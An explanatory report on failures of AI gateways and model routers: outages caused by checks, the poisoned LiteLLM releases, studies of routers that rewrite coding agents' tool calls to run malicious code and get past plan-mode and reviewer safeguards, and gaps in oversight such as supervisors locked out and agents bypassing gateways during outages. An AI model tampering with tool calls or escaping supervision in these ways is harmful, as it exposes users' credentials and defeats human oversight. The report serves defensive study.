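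Several of Cloudflare's controls over people and devices failed in ways that would matter for overseeing agents. Cloudflare Access checks identities before letting anyone into a company's internal applications. It is designed to deny access when it fails, so during the outage it refused every login that relied on a person's identity. Programs with a service token, a stored credential for software, could still log in. An agent with such a token could have kept using an application while the employee supposed to supervise it was locked out.

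The outage also caused some logs to be lost. Cloudflare can log the commands that people or programs send to a company's servers, but sessions that were already open continued without saving their logs. Companies can also require employees' laptops to send traffic through Cloudflare, and they have an emergency control to disconnect the laptops. That control didn't work because it also relied on the failed data store. A stop button for agents could fail in the same way, so engineers would benefit from testing it while the gateway is down.

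In one case, Cloudflare's Turnstile, a test for telling human visitors from automated programs, couldn't verify its passes, so engineers used a switch that relaxed the check and let visitors continue. While the switch was on, someone could use a valid pass more than once, which is normally impossible. Cloudflare could make this choice because a reused pass to a website usually does little harm.

### Detectors that brought down what they protected

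CrowdStrike sells security software that detects attacks on companies' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent new detection data to Windows computers. The data required 21 values, but the program that used it supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read outside the memory it was supposed to use. The program ran inside the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

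CrowdStrike withdrew the data after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already reached 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages and so has a commercial interest in the subject, used a model to estimate direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. No other outage described here has a loss estimate of similar size.

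Recovery was slow because a computer that crashed on starting usually couldn't download the fix. In many cases, someone had to start it in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, this could require a recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had also crashed. At ten minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million computers would take about 1.4 million hours. Google turned off its faulty check everywhere in 40 minutes because it controlled all the machines the check ran on. This faster recovery is an argument for putting agents' checks in a central gateway instead of on every laptop, although a gateway failure would stop the agents on all the laptops.

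Cloudflare had a longer outage of its own on 18 November 2025. One of its services uses a model to estimate how likely each request to a website is to come from an automated program. The model relies on a file that Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes and sends to its whole network to keep up with new kinds of attack. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions meant to improve security. The change caused a query to return duplicate entries, which pushed the file from its usual 60 or so features to over a fixed limit of 200. The software that carried customers' traffic crashed when it tried to load the file.

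An outage disrupted most of Cloudflare's core traffic from about 11:28 to 14:30 UTC, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare described the outage as its worst since 2019. Many users couldn't reach sites including ChatGPT and the social network X. Cloudflare didn't publish an estimate of the financial loss.

Engineers first suspected an attack. The database was partway through the permissions change, so it sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network recovered and failed again every few minutes. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence. Engineers took almost three hours to identify the file as the cause and stop sending it out. After they fixed the file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard that customers use to change their settings.

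The same bad file affected customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software differently. Their traffic kept flowing, but every visitor received a score of zero, which marked them as certainly automated. Customers who blocked automated programs therefore turned away human visitors. An agent gateway could likewise keep running while its detector classified every call as harmful, or every call as safe. An operator who monitored only whether the gateway was running wouldn't notice.

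Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December (ThousandEyes, 2025). It was changing its web firewall to protect customers from a newly discovered software flaw, and the change caused errors in about 28% of its web traffic for around 25 minutes.

The Google, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures suggest why checks are particularly prone to this. An attack detector needs current data to be useful, so operators update its data often and test each update less thoroughly than a new version of the program. The program usually checks data from outsiders carefully but may accept files from its own company with less checking. CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's programs both crashed on such a file, and one of Cloudflare's first promises after its November failure was to treat its own configuration files as carefully as user input.

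### Outages with other causes

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had a long outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began in software that maintains a network address, rather than in a check. The address was for a database called DynamoDB in AWS's oldest region, in Virginia. Two copies of the software were running at the same time. A delayed copy replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, and the other copy then deleted the old list as out of date. This left the record empty, so programs that looked up the database got no address.

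AWS restored the record in less than three hours, but other services in the region didn't fully recover until early afternoon, about 14 hours after the outage began. The AWS systems that manage the computers customers rent depended on the database. When it came back, they tried to reconnect with so many machines at once that they fell behind, and engineers had to throttle the work. Health checks, which are meant to take broken equipment out of service, then prolonged the outage by removing equipment that worked. Engineers restored capacity by turning off the automatic removal.

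On 21 October 2016, attackers flooded the servers of Dyn, a company that ran name servers for popular websites, in two main waves over several hours. They used internet-connected cameras and video recorders infected with Mirai malware, and Dyn later estimated that up to 100,000 devices had taken part. The attack left users in parts of the United States and Europe unable to reach sites such as Twitter, Netflix and PayPal.

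Dyn had to separate the attack from ordinary traffic that looked much like it. Resolvers that got no answer retried their queries, and Dyn reported that these legitimate retries raised traffic to 10 or 20 times its normal volume. Dyn needed better filtering, so its case counts against any simple conclusion that shared services should have fewer checks.

Visa Europe's payment system was disrupted for ten hours on 1 June 2018, even though the company had two data centres that could each process all its European payments alone. A network switch in the main centre failed only partially, so the backup switch didn't take over as it should have. The faulty centre also kept disrupting the healthy one until engineers managed to shut it down several hours later. About 5.2 million payments failed, roughly a tenth of those that customers attempted. At the worst moments, the failure rate in the UK was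 about 35%.

### How strong is the case against checks?

The table compares the main outages by what failed first and how checks affected the course of the outage.

| Outage | First failure | Part played by checks |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Authorisation and quota checks, after a faulty rule | Caused the outage |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Attack detector, after faulty detection data | Caused the outage |
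| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Detector for automated visitors, after an oversized file | Caused the outage |
| AWS, October 2025 | Software that updates addresses | Health checks delayed recovery |
| Dyn, October 2016 | Name servers under attack | Filtering was too weak |
| Visa Europe, June 2018 | Network switch | Fault detection failed to trigger the backup |

These cases show that a checking component can stop the services it protects, and that the damage can be worldwide. They can't show how often checks cause outages compared with other faults. All six are famous because they were large, and a component can cause an outage that large only if it sits in front of many systems, as checks often do. A list of famous outages would therefore include many failed checks even if checks were no less reliable than other software.

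In the Uptime Institute's surveys of data centre operators, however, which are less selective than individual incidents, power problems have repeatedly been the leading cause of serious outages. The surveys concentrate on buildings and equipment, so they probably undercount software failures like Google's. Even so, a company that worried only about its gateway's checks would overlook more ordinary dangers such as power loss.

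Updates explain more of these outages than checking does. Google, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare all had failures after new data reached many machines without a gradual rollout. The AWS outage also came from software that made changes automatically, although that software did no checking. Google's 2016 book on running reliable services attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. A gateway with a small, rarely changed set of rules may therefore be much less dangerous than one that receives new detection data every few minutes.

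OpenAI's reports on smaller incidents add to the evidence that checks can make outages worse. On 23 July 2026, maintenance by one of its infrastructure providers went wrong and cut off network traffic in one region. OpenAI (2026) reports that after about three and a half hours, services had begun to recover, but then the provider's automatic protection against flooding attacks switched on in other regions and started dropping traffic. Full recovery took another three hours and ten minutes, nearly half of the outage's total length. OpenAI doesn't explain what set off the protection, but a rush of returning traffic can look much like an attack.

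Two days later, a configuration change prevented an internal service from retrieving user data, which broke authentication. Engineers reversed the change after 51 minutes and blocked its reuse. OpenAI found that a bug had kept the block from working, so an automatic process reinstalled the change and users had another 34 minutes of errors. In an earlier case, OpenAI had misconfigured its own rules against flooding attacks, which left up to 20% of affected page loads without a visible response. These incidents aren't a random sample either, and nobody has a matching count of the attacks and overloads that the same protections prevented. That comparison would matter most to someone deciding how many checks a gateway should run.

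### Three AI services on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed within an hour and a half. The times below combine those given in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

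| Service | Start (UTC) | Recovery (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | An outage at the Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | about 14:43 | about 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

All three were impaired for about 34 minutes. Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google hadn't confirmed an outage or listed one in its service history. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* found no broad failure at AWS, Microsoft Azure or Cloudflare that could explain the overlap.

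An outage at a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis that affected Grok may also have affected Claude. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes the company's apology to unnamed partners that also used the centre. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reported in June that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month to use Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. However, SpaceXAI has more than one site in the area and didn't identify the one that failed, and Anthropic didn't name an outside provider.

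The technical details fit this explanation but don't confirm it. Claude's interface returned overload errors, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Losing part of a rented data centre could cause these errors, but so could a sudden rise in demand or a software fault. The seven-minute gap between the two recorded start times doesn't settle the cause either, because companies often estimate these times afterwards.

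Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to be down at once, and a rough calculation supports this. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* puts availability over the preceding 90 days at 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If the two failed independently, both would be down together for about three minutes every 90 days, which adds up to one 34-minute overlap roughly every three years. Assuming Grok was available 99.5% of the time and also failed independently, all three would be down together for that long only about once in 600 years.

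This figure makes coincidence look less likely than it is. Outages are probably more common during American working hours, when demand is high and engineers make more changes. If they all fell within 50 hours of the week, the 600 years would shrink to about 50 years. People also calculate such odds only after noticing something striking. Still, a shared failure of Claude and Grok would make the morning's outages much less surprising, because only ChatGPT's routing error would then be a coincidence. No evidence connects the routing error to Memphis, and the reports contain no confirmed cause linking the outages.

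A customer with contracts at all three companies would have had similar trouble whether or not the outages shared a cause. If a router sent the plant's requests to Claude and kept Grok and ChatGPT in reserve, both reserves might have been unavailable when it needed them. But OpenAI's incident reports refer mainly to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, and it is unclear how much the failure affected the developer interface that a router would use. A model on the plant's own machines would have been a more reliable reserve, if it was good enough for the job.

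### What the records leave out about gateways and agents

AI providers publish fairly detailed status records, but there is less evidence on hosted gateways. Cloudflare's 97% error rate was the peak in a single incident, so it doesn't show how reliable AI Gateway was in an ordinary month. A gateway's uptime can also be misleading if the operator counts only its own failures. The gateway may be working while the model a customer needs is down, or it may accept every request and return bad answers.

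Despite that gap, the providers' figures show how useful a router could be. An agent that uses only Claude would lose about 13 hours in 90 days at the rate reported for Claude's website. With a router that is available 99.9% of the time and switches instantly to ChatGPT's models, it would lose about 2.2 hours, nearly all of them to router outages. This assumes that the two providers fail independently and that either model can do the job. The missing records matter because with a router available only 99% of the time, the agent would lose about 22 hours, more than with Claude alone.

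There is even less evidence about what agents do during an outage. Operators count failed requests but rarely report what the programs that sent them did next. The best available evidence concerns conventional software. GitLab's automated jobs piled up and were still delayed after Google's services returned. During the attack on Dyn, resolvers added to the traffic by repeating their queries, and Cloudflare had to handle both retries and a surge of logins.

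On the evening of 2 June 2026, a fault caused OpenAI to reject requests from its coding agent, Codex, for about two and a quarter hours. The rejections carried error code 429, which normally means that the sender has made too many requests, so they could easily have misled the agent. A well-behaved program responds by slowing down, which would have reduced the load but not fixed the fault. An agent with other accounts or providers might have switched to them and concluded that it was following the rules. OpenAI's report doesn't describe how the agents responded.

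The outage of 3 September also interfered with supervision. Some people direct Codex from a phone while it works on a computer, and OpenAI warned that they might have to pair the phone again after the outage. This is a minor inconvenience for a programmer sitting at the computer, but a supervisor who is away from it would be unable to stop the agent.

Gateway operators could supply most of the missing evidence from their own logs. They could count how many agents kept retrying during an outage, how many switched to another provider, and how many repeated an order or payment after service returned. The logs wouldn't include activity that bypassed the gateway, and agents have more reason to bypass it during an outage.

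## What happens when an intermediary is broken into or dishonest?

Anyone who breaks into a gateway, or runs one dishonestly, can use its keys to the services behind it and can read and change agents' messages. In 2026, attackers twice put credential-stealing code into releases of the open-source gateway LiteLLM, and researchers found nine model routers that altered agents' tool calls to run malicious code.

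### One guarded store or fifty loose keys

Storing logins in the bottling plant's gateway gives a thief fewer places to find them, but it makes the gateway a more valuable target. Suppose 50 agents each need their own login. Each year, a thief has a 2% chance of breaking into any particular agent's machine and a 1% chance of breaking into the well-guarded gateway.

| Where the keys are | Chance of any theft in a year | Keys lost in a theft | Average keys lost per year |
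|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 in the gateway | 1% | 50 | 0.5 |
| One on each agent's machine | 64% | Usually 1 or 2 | 1 |
| A copy of all 50 on every machine | 64% | 50 | 32 |

On average, the gateway loses half as many keys as the agents' machines would. With one key on each machine, the plant has to replace a key or two in most years, whereas the gateway will probably lose none for decades and then lose them all at once. If every machine holds a copy of all the keys, thefts are frequent and each one exposes every key, so avoiding a central store helps only if each agent gets just its own key.

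The 1% also depends on what the gateway holds. If each key is worth $500 to a thief, an agent's machine with one key is worth $500 and a gateway with 50 keys is worth $25,000, so the gateway will attract more capable thieves. Keys to AI models are easy to exploit because they give access to computing that somebody else pays for. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that the intruder who broke into LiteLLM's internal systems in October mainly searched them for such keys.

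A gateway's logs can become a second store of secrets. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that LiteLLM found Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes included a user's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub in a response. A gateway that logs full responses would keep a copy of that token. Such detailed logs help investigators reconstruct an incident, but a thief who obtained them could also use the secrets they contain.

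### The poisoned releases of March 2026

The first attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used to look for known flaws. The build system tests and publishes new versions of LiteLLM. A group called TeamPCP had compromised Trivy, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the build system didn't restrict the scanner to a known version and ran it in an environment that also contained the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers got those passwords through the compromised scanner.

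On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python packages. At 10:52 they uploaded a second version, which ran its code whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

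A mistake in the attackers' code exposed the attack, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. The second version started copies of itself without limit, which crashed a system at the company FutureSearch at 11:48, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how hundreds of bots then flooded the public warning with junk, and how someone using the owner's account closed it as "not planned".

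Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, and the packages were deleted by 16:00, more than five hours after the first upload. The 40-minute figure is hard to reconcile with Integrity360's timeline, in which FutureSearch discovered the problem 69 minutes after the first upload. A firm checking its records should therefore use the maintainers' warning period, from 10:39 to 16:00.

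### Downloads, exposure and theft

In August, the security company CloudSEK (2026) said it had identified more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines that the attack may have affected. A pipeline is an automated process that builds or tests a program, and one large firm can have hundreds. SC Media says the figures come from CloudSEK's reconstruction of the exposure and need independent verification.

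A download shows only that a machine fetched the package. A system was exposed if it ran the malicious code where that code could read secrets, and those secrets were stolen if they reached the attackers. The strongest public evidence of theft is a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack. Markovic reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services, Samsung and Cisco. But a company's domain can appear in such an archive because a supplier's files mention it, and a stolen key may already have expired. Neither count shows how many credentials still worked or were used.

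### A key that nobody cancelled

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system, began replacing permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones, and started signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. The October attackers got around these measures by taking control of the official release process.

Wang traces the breach to 27 May, when a file published by mistake revealed the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental orchestrator for coding agents. Staff quickly removed the file and listed the keys in it for revocation, but never revoked the master key. An intruder used it on 10 October, 136 days after it was exposed.

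The platform's agents only needed to propose code changes, but the platform held a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The intruder copied this token, gained control of all the company's code on GitHub, and used that access to take two engineers' tokens. Releases normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it, and the intruder used one engineer's token for each step. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the intruder remove the rule anyway.

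| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| How the attackers got in | Compromised scanner with access to publishing passwords | Unrevoked key to an agent platform |
| Malicious release | Uploaded outside the official process | Built and signed by the official process |
| Time available | About 40 minutes on PyPI before quarantine | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI, 2 hours 34 minutes as a Docker image |
| Official Docker images | Safe | Malicious |

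A signature proves which key signed a release, but not that the people entitled to use that key approved the contents. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) points out that the official pipeline had signed the malicious version. Customers who checked the signature in October would therefore have found nothing wrong.

### Firms that run their own copies

Both attacks struck the software package rather than a central service. The March attack didn't affect the hosted gateway that LiteLLM also sells. A breach at an outside operator couldn't expose firms that ran their own copies, but one poisoned release could still reach them all.

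These firms also had to clean up separately. Each had to find out whether it had installed a malicious version, possibly as a hidden part of another AI tool, and then replace every credential on the affected machines, because removing the package didn't disable the stolen keys. The operator of a hosted gateway could have replaced its software and keys for all customers at once, but a thief who broke into the gateway could also have reached all those customers at once.

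Separate copies give some protection if firms update them at different times. Suppose 10,000 firms each update once a month, at random moments. Only about 24 would update during the 104 minutes that October's release was on PyPI. If their build systems instead fetched the newest version every hour, all 10,000 would receive it.

The usual defence is to pin the software, which means installing only an exact version that the firm has chosen. A firm that also waited a day before accepting any new version would have avoided both malicious releases. But an old version may contain known flaws. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes one that let any logged-in user make LiteLLM send its stored provider keys to an address the user chose. Fixed versions appeared on 9 August, but a firm that had pinned any earlier release was still vulnerable.

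Waiting to upgrade has also become riskier. LiteLLM (2026) warned in October that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. It now plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws early to customers who can use a private registry, while everyone else will receive them at the same time as the attackers.

### Routers that steal and tamper

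Sometimes the intermediary's own operator steals from users. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid model routers from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and 400 free ones from public online communities. According to Crosley, the researchers connected a coding agent to each router in an isolated environment, ran every tool call that came back, and monitored network connections and file changes. They also sent decoy credentials through the routers to see whether anyone would use them.

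| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to run malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a decoy cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with a decoy key | 0 | 1 |

These numbers come from a cheap and loosely controlled part of the market. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it excluded routers built for large companies, so the 2% rate of tampering among free routers can't be applied to OpenRouter or to a firm's own gateway. The paid group is too small for a useful estimate, because even in a random sample, a result of one router in 28 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

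Tests like these can also miss dishonest routers. One router behaved normally for its first 50 requests, so a shorter test would have found nothing wrong. Another tampered only when an agent was working in certain programming languages and running commands without human approval. Customers also cannot tell when an operator copies a password but never uses it.

An honest router can also pass its traffic to a dishonest one, because operators buy access from one another and customers choose only the first router in the chain. Liu and colleagues set up relays with deliberately weak security, and other people were soon sending traffic through them. The relays handled about 2 billion tokens and received 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval.

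A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 more conventional relays, which accepted ordinary online payments, and confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 responses. If each response had the same chance of containing one, the true rate would very likely be below one in 1,100. But the test requests were separate and harmless, with no long agent sessions and no credentials worth stealing, so they could have missed the conditional attacks that Liu and colleagues observed.

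The irregularities that Wu and colleagues did find mostly concerned money and quality. Seven of the ten cheaper relays gave answers that differed measurably from those of an official model, compared with two of the other ten. These relays may have substituted a cheaper model, but altered instructions could have the same effect. The difference between the price groups was also not statistically significant. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls that the request had explicitly forbidden.

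Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. If a router added even 4,200 tokens to each of the plant's ten requests for buying one seal, the plant would pay for 137,000 input tokens instead of 95,000. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the relays had sent additional text or only changed the count.

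### What a coding agent does with a changed reply

A tampered reply does harm only if the agent acts on it. In July, Fu, Li and colleagues tested whether Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode would act on such replies (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, 2026). They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, including ones that stole data, installed harmful packages or introduced bugs, and inserted each into three programming tasks. None of the agents blocked any of the calls.

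Stricter settings didn't help either. Claude Code has a planning mode that is not supposed to change files, but it enforces this only through instructions to the model, which the router bypasses by changing the model's reply afterwards. Some agents asked a second model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same router.

The malicious calls also lowered the share of tasks completed successfully by only one to seven percentage points, depending on the model, so a programmer could receive a working fix and have no reason to look further. The study used only three tasks and left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so it provides little evidence of how often an attentive programmer would catch such a change.

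Fu and colleagues then added two defences to Claude Code. A list of permitted websites and packages stopped 31–44% of the malicious calls. A reviewing model that connected directly to its provider, bypassing the router, stopped 39–64%. Both defences also blocked legitimate work, and with the worst-performing reviewer, about half of the blocked actions were harmless.

Liu and colleagues had more success with a list of permitted sites and packages, which blocked every malicious sample in their tests. But all of those samples were of types the list was designed to catch. When they tested an attacker who knew about the list, it blocked nothing, because the attacker could host the malicious code on a permitted site.

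### Keys that are worth less to a thief

Narrow and short-lived credentials reduce what a thief gains. If the token in LiteLLM's agent platform had only let its holder propose changes, the intruder couldn't have used it to change the release process. If the credentials stolen in March had expired after 15 minutes, the archive that Hudson Rock analysed in August would have been far less dangerous. Spending limits also help protect keys to AI models. If a stolen key is limited to $50 a day and the owner takes ten days to notice, the thief can spend at most $500.

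These measures protect less against an intruder who stays inside the gateway, because the gateway has to obtain new credentials as old ones expire, and the intruder can keep collecting them. Narrow credentials also have to cover the agent's real work, so if the plant's purchasing agent is allowed to order seals for up to $1,000, anyone who steals its key can do the same.

### Signing the reply

Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their responses. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool it called, the arguments and a random number chosen by the agent's software. The random number would prevent a router from reusing an old reply. If a router changed "quantity 1" to "quantity 10", the signature would no longer match and the agent's software would refuse the call. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that offered this.

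The agent's software would also have to require a signature on every response from the provider. Otherwise, a dishonest router could alter a reply, remove its signature and present it as one the provider hadn't signed. Streamed replies are harder to protect, because an agent may act on the first part before the signature for the whole reply arrives. A gateway that legitimately edits responses, for example to remove personal data, would also invalidate the signature.

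A signature also doesn't protect secrets in the request, because the router reads the agent's passwords and files before the provider writes a response it could sign.

### Sealing the router

Xie and colleagues built a prototype router whose operator can neither read nor change the traffic. It handles customers' messages in a hardware enclave, an isolated area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. In a step called attestation, the hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the program inside. Software on the customer's machine compares this fingerprint with that of code the customer has reviewed, and sends nothing unless they match. The enclave then forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list. Billing and the choice of account stay outside the enclave, where the operator can see how many tokens a request used but not its contents.

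The security adds little delay. In the prototype, a small request took a median of 5.7 milliseconds longer than without a router. An ordinary router running the same code would have added 3.7 milliseconds, so sealing added only 2.0. The added delay rose to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request, and opening a session took another 12. A 1-megabyte request took 52 milliseconds longer, and the plant's ten requests are all far smaller than that, so together they would add at most about half a second to the roughly ten seconds the model's answers take.

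The sealed part contains only 851 lines of code, which comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse a checkpoint completely. Customers still need to do that analysis, because attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless. When the researchers planted ten faults in a small test version, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight.

The operator can still refuse service and observe the size and timing of encrypted messages, which can be enough to reconstruct some of the text. Hardware flaws could also defeat the enclave's protection. For a router that attracts thieves, the biggest gap is that the prototype keeps the AI providers' keys outside the enclave, so an intruder in the operator's ordinary systems could steal them even though the conversations were safe. Xie and colleagues suggest encrypting the keys so that only the enclave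 can use them, but they haven't built this.

Sealing also prevents an honest operator from inspecting agents' calls for signs of trouble. The plant could inspect them on its own machines before sending them to the router. It could also ask the operator to put the inspection inside the enclave, but that would make the sealed program longer and harder to review.

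## Who can watch or cut off users through an intermediary?

The operator of an intermediary can watch its users and refuse to serve them. Anyone who can give the operator orders can do the same, such as a government, a court or a business partner the operator depends on. Someone who steals a gateway's keys gains some of this power too, but most people who use this power do so openly and believe the law allows it.

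### Two powers over a hub

*Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two powers that a state can gain from a network hub. It can collect the information that passes through, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, and it can exclude others from the hub or threaten to. To use either power, the state needs legal or physical control over the hub, along with suitable laws and agencies. The United States had all of these for international payments. On the internet, it collected data from American technology companies on a large scale but rarely cut other countries off, partly because it had few legal tools for doing so and partly because officials thought an open internet served American interests.

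One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks. Banks founded it in 1973 because they feared depending on a messaging system developed by a competitor, the First National City Bank of New York. Each new member made SWIFT more useful to the others, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, making it a much larger hub than the one the banks had wanted to avoid.

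In 1992 SWIFT refused to share its records with an international body that fights money laundering, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, and SWIFT found this hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006.

Since 2010 an agreement between the European Union and the United States has limited the US Treasury's searches of SWIFT data. According to the European Commission, the Treasury may search for a person only with existing evidence of a link to terrorism or its financing, and it must delete unextracted data within five years. Overseers review the searches, and SWIFT employs a full-time auditor. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* reports a claim that the program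 gave European governments more than 58,000 investigative leads from 2019 to 2021.

The leads suggest that investigators found the data useful, but the count doesn't show how many attacks they prevented or whether the police could have got the same information elsewhere. The safeguards are also hard to verify from outside. The European Commission (2012) noted that its review teams had not used log files to check the system themselves. When reports in 2013 alleged that the United States had accessed SWIFT data outside the agreement, the Commission welcomed American assurances that it had not (L24, *EU-US agreements*).

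Governments could also use SWIFT to exclude banks. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, required it to disconnect Iranian banks, and the ban became a central issue in the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. SWIFT disconnected important Iranian banks again in 2018 under the threat of American sanctions, although the EU opposed this. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU excluded seven Russian banks in March 2022 and three more in June, including Sberbank, the country's largest. It left Gazprombank connected because European countries paid for Russian gas through it. Russia had started building its own messaging system in 2014, and payments within the country continued. Governments also froze much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves, so it is hard to tell how much of the economic damage the exclusion caused.

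Model routers are much better suited to watching users than to excluding them. Exclusion works only if the user has nowhere else to go, which is rarely true of model routers. Observation works for as long as the user stays with the intermediary, and customers who don't notice that someone is reading their requests have no reason to leave.

### What an agent's records reveal

Tomašev and colleagues want standard logs to include prompts, tool calls and the state of an agent's surroundings, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. An outsider would learn far more about the bottling plant from these details than from its payments.

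| What an outsider might want to know | Card network's record | Model router's log |
|---|---|---|
| What the plant bought | Merchant, amount and time | The exact part, the quantity and the quotes it rejected |
| Why it bought it | Nothing | A pump has failed and must run again by Thursday |
| What else it is doing | Other card purchases | Every job that its agents run through the same account |
| What it may do next | Little | Plans, including ones it later dropped |

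The last of the purchasing agent's ten requests contains 14,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 words, whereas a payment message has at most a few dozen short fields. The router's operator can also connect unrelated jobs. If the plant's agents order a seal, look for cheaper insurance and draft redundancy letters in the same week, each outside firm learns about only one of these jobs, but the operator could conclude that the plant is in financial trouble.

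This applies to individuals too. A woman might use an agent to book a clinic appointment, check the rules on sick leave and write to her union. The clinic, her employer and the union would each know part of this, but the agent's operator would know all of it. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect companies that run such agents to know their users "like a close friend". They argue that today's targeted advertising relies on statistical patterns and has little effect on any one person, while an agent could choose its timing and wording for each user. This is a forecast, and the paper does not measure the effect.

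A company that runs its own gateway keeps these records from outsiders but can read them itself. If an employee asks the company's agent how to report harassment, the managers she wants to complain about may be able to see her question.

### When stored records find new uses

In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted the conversations as possible evidence. OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days. The order covered most consumer accounts and much of the traffic through the developer interface, but not business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended in September. In November the court ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations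 after removing details that could identify users.

A judge overrode OpenAI's promise to delete users' conversations, even though the users weren't parties to the lawsuit. This didn't affect customers whose data OpenAI had never stored.

Intruders can also benefit from access that a company builds for the police. A 1994 American law requires telephone companies to design their networks so that investigators with a court order can listen in. In 2024 the US government disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group it links to China, had broken into several of these companies. The hackers stole call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information about court-ordered surveillance, which a foreign intelligence service could use to learn which of its spies the FBI was watching.

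Officials haven't said that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, and the hackers could have stolen call records without them. But the systems held information more valuable than those records. A gateway's list of suspicious agents would be similarly useful to a fraudster who wanted to know whether anyone had noticed him.

### Losing service without a hearing

Private companies can exclude a customer faster than a court can. In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. Within about ten days, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it, although no court had convicted it of anything. WikiLeaks later said the block had cost it 95% of its revenue. In April 2013, more than two years after the block began, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a local card processor to accept the payments again.

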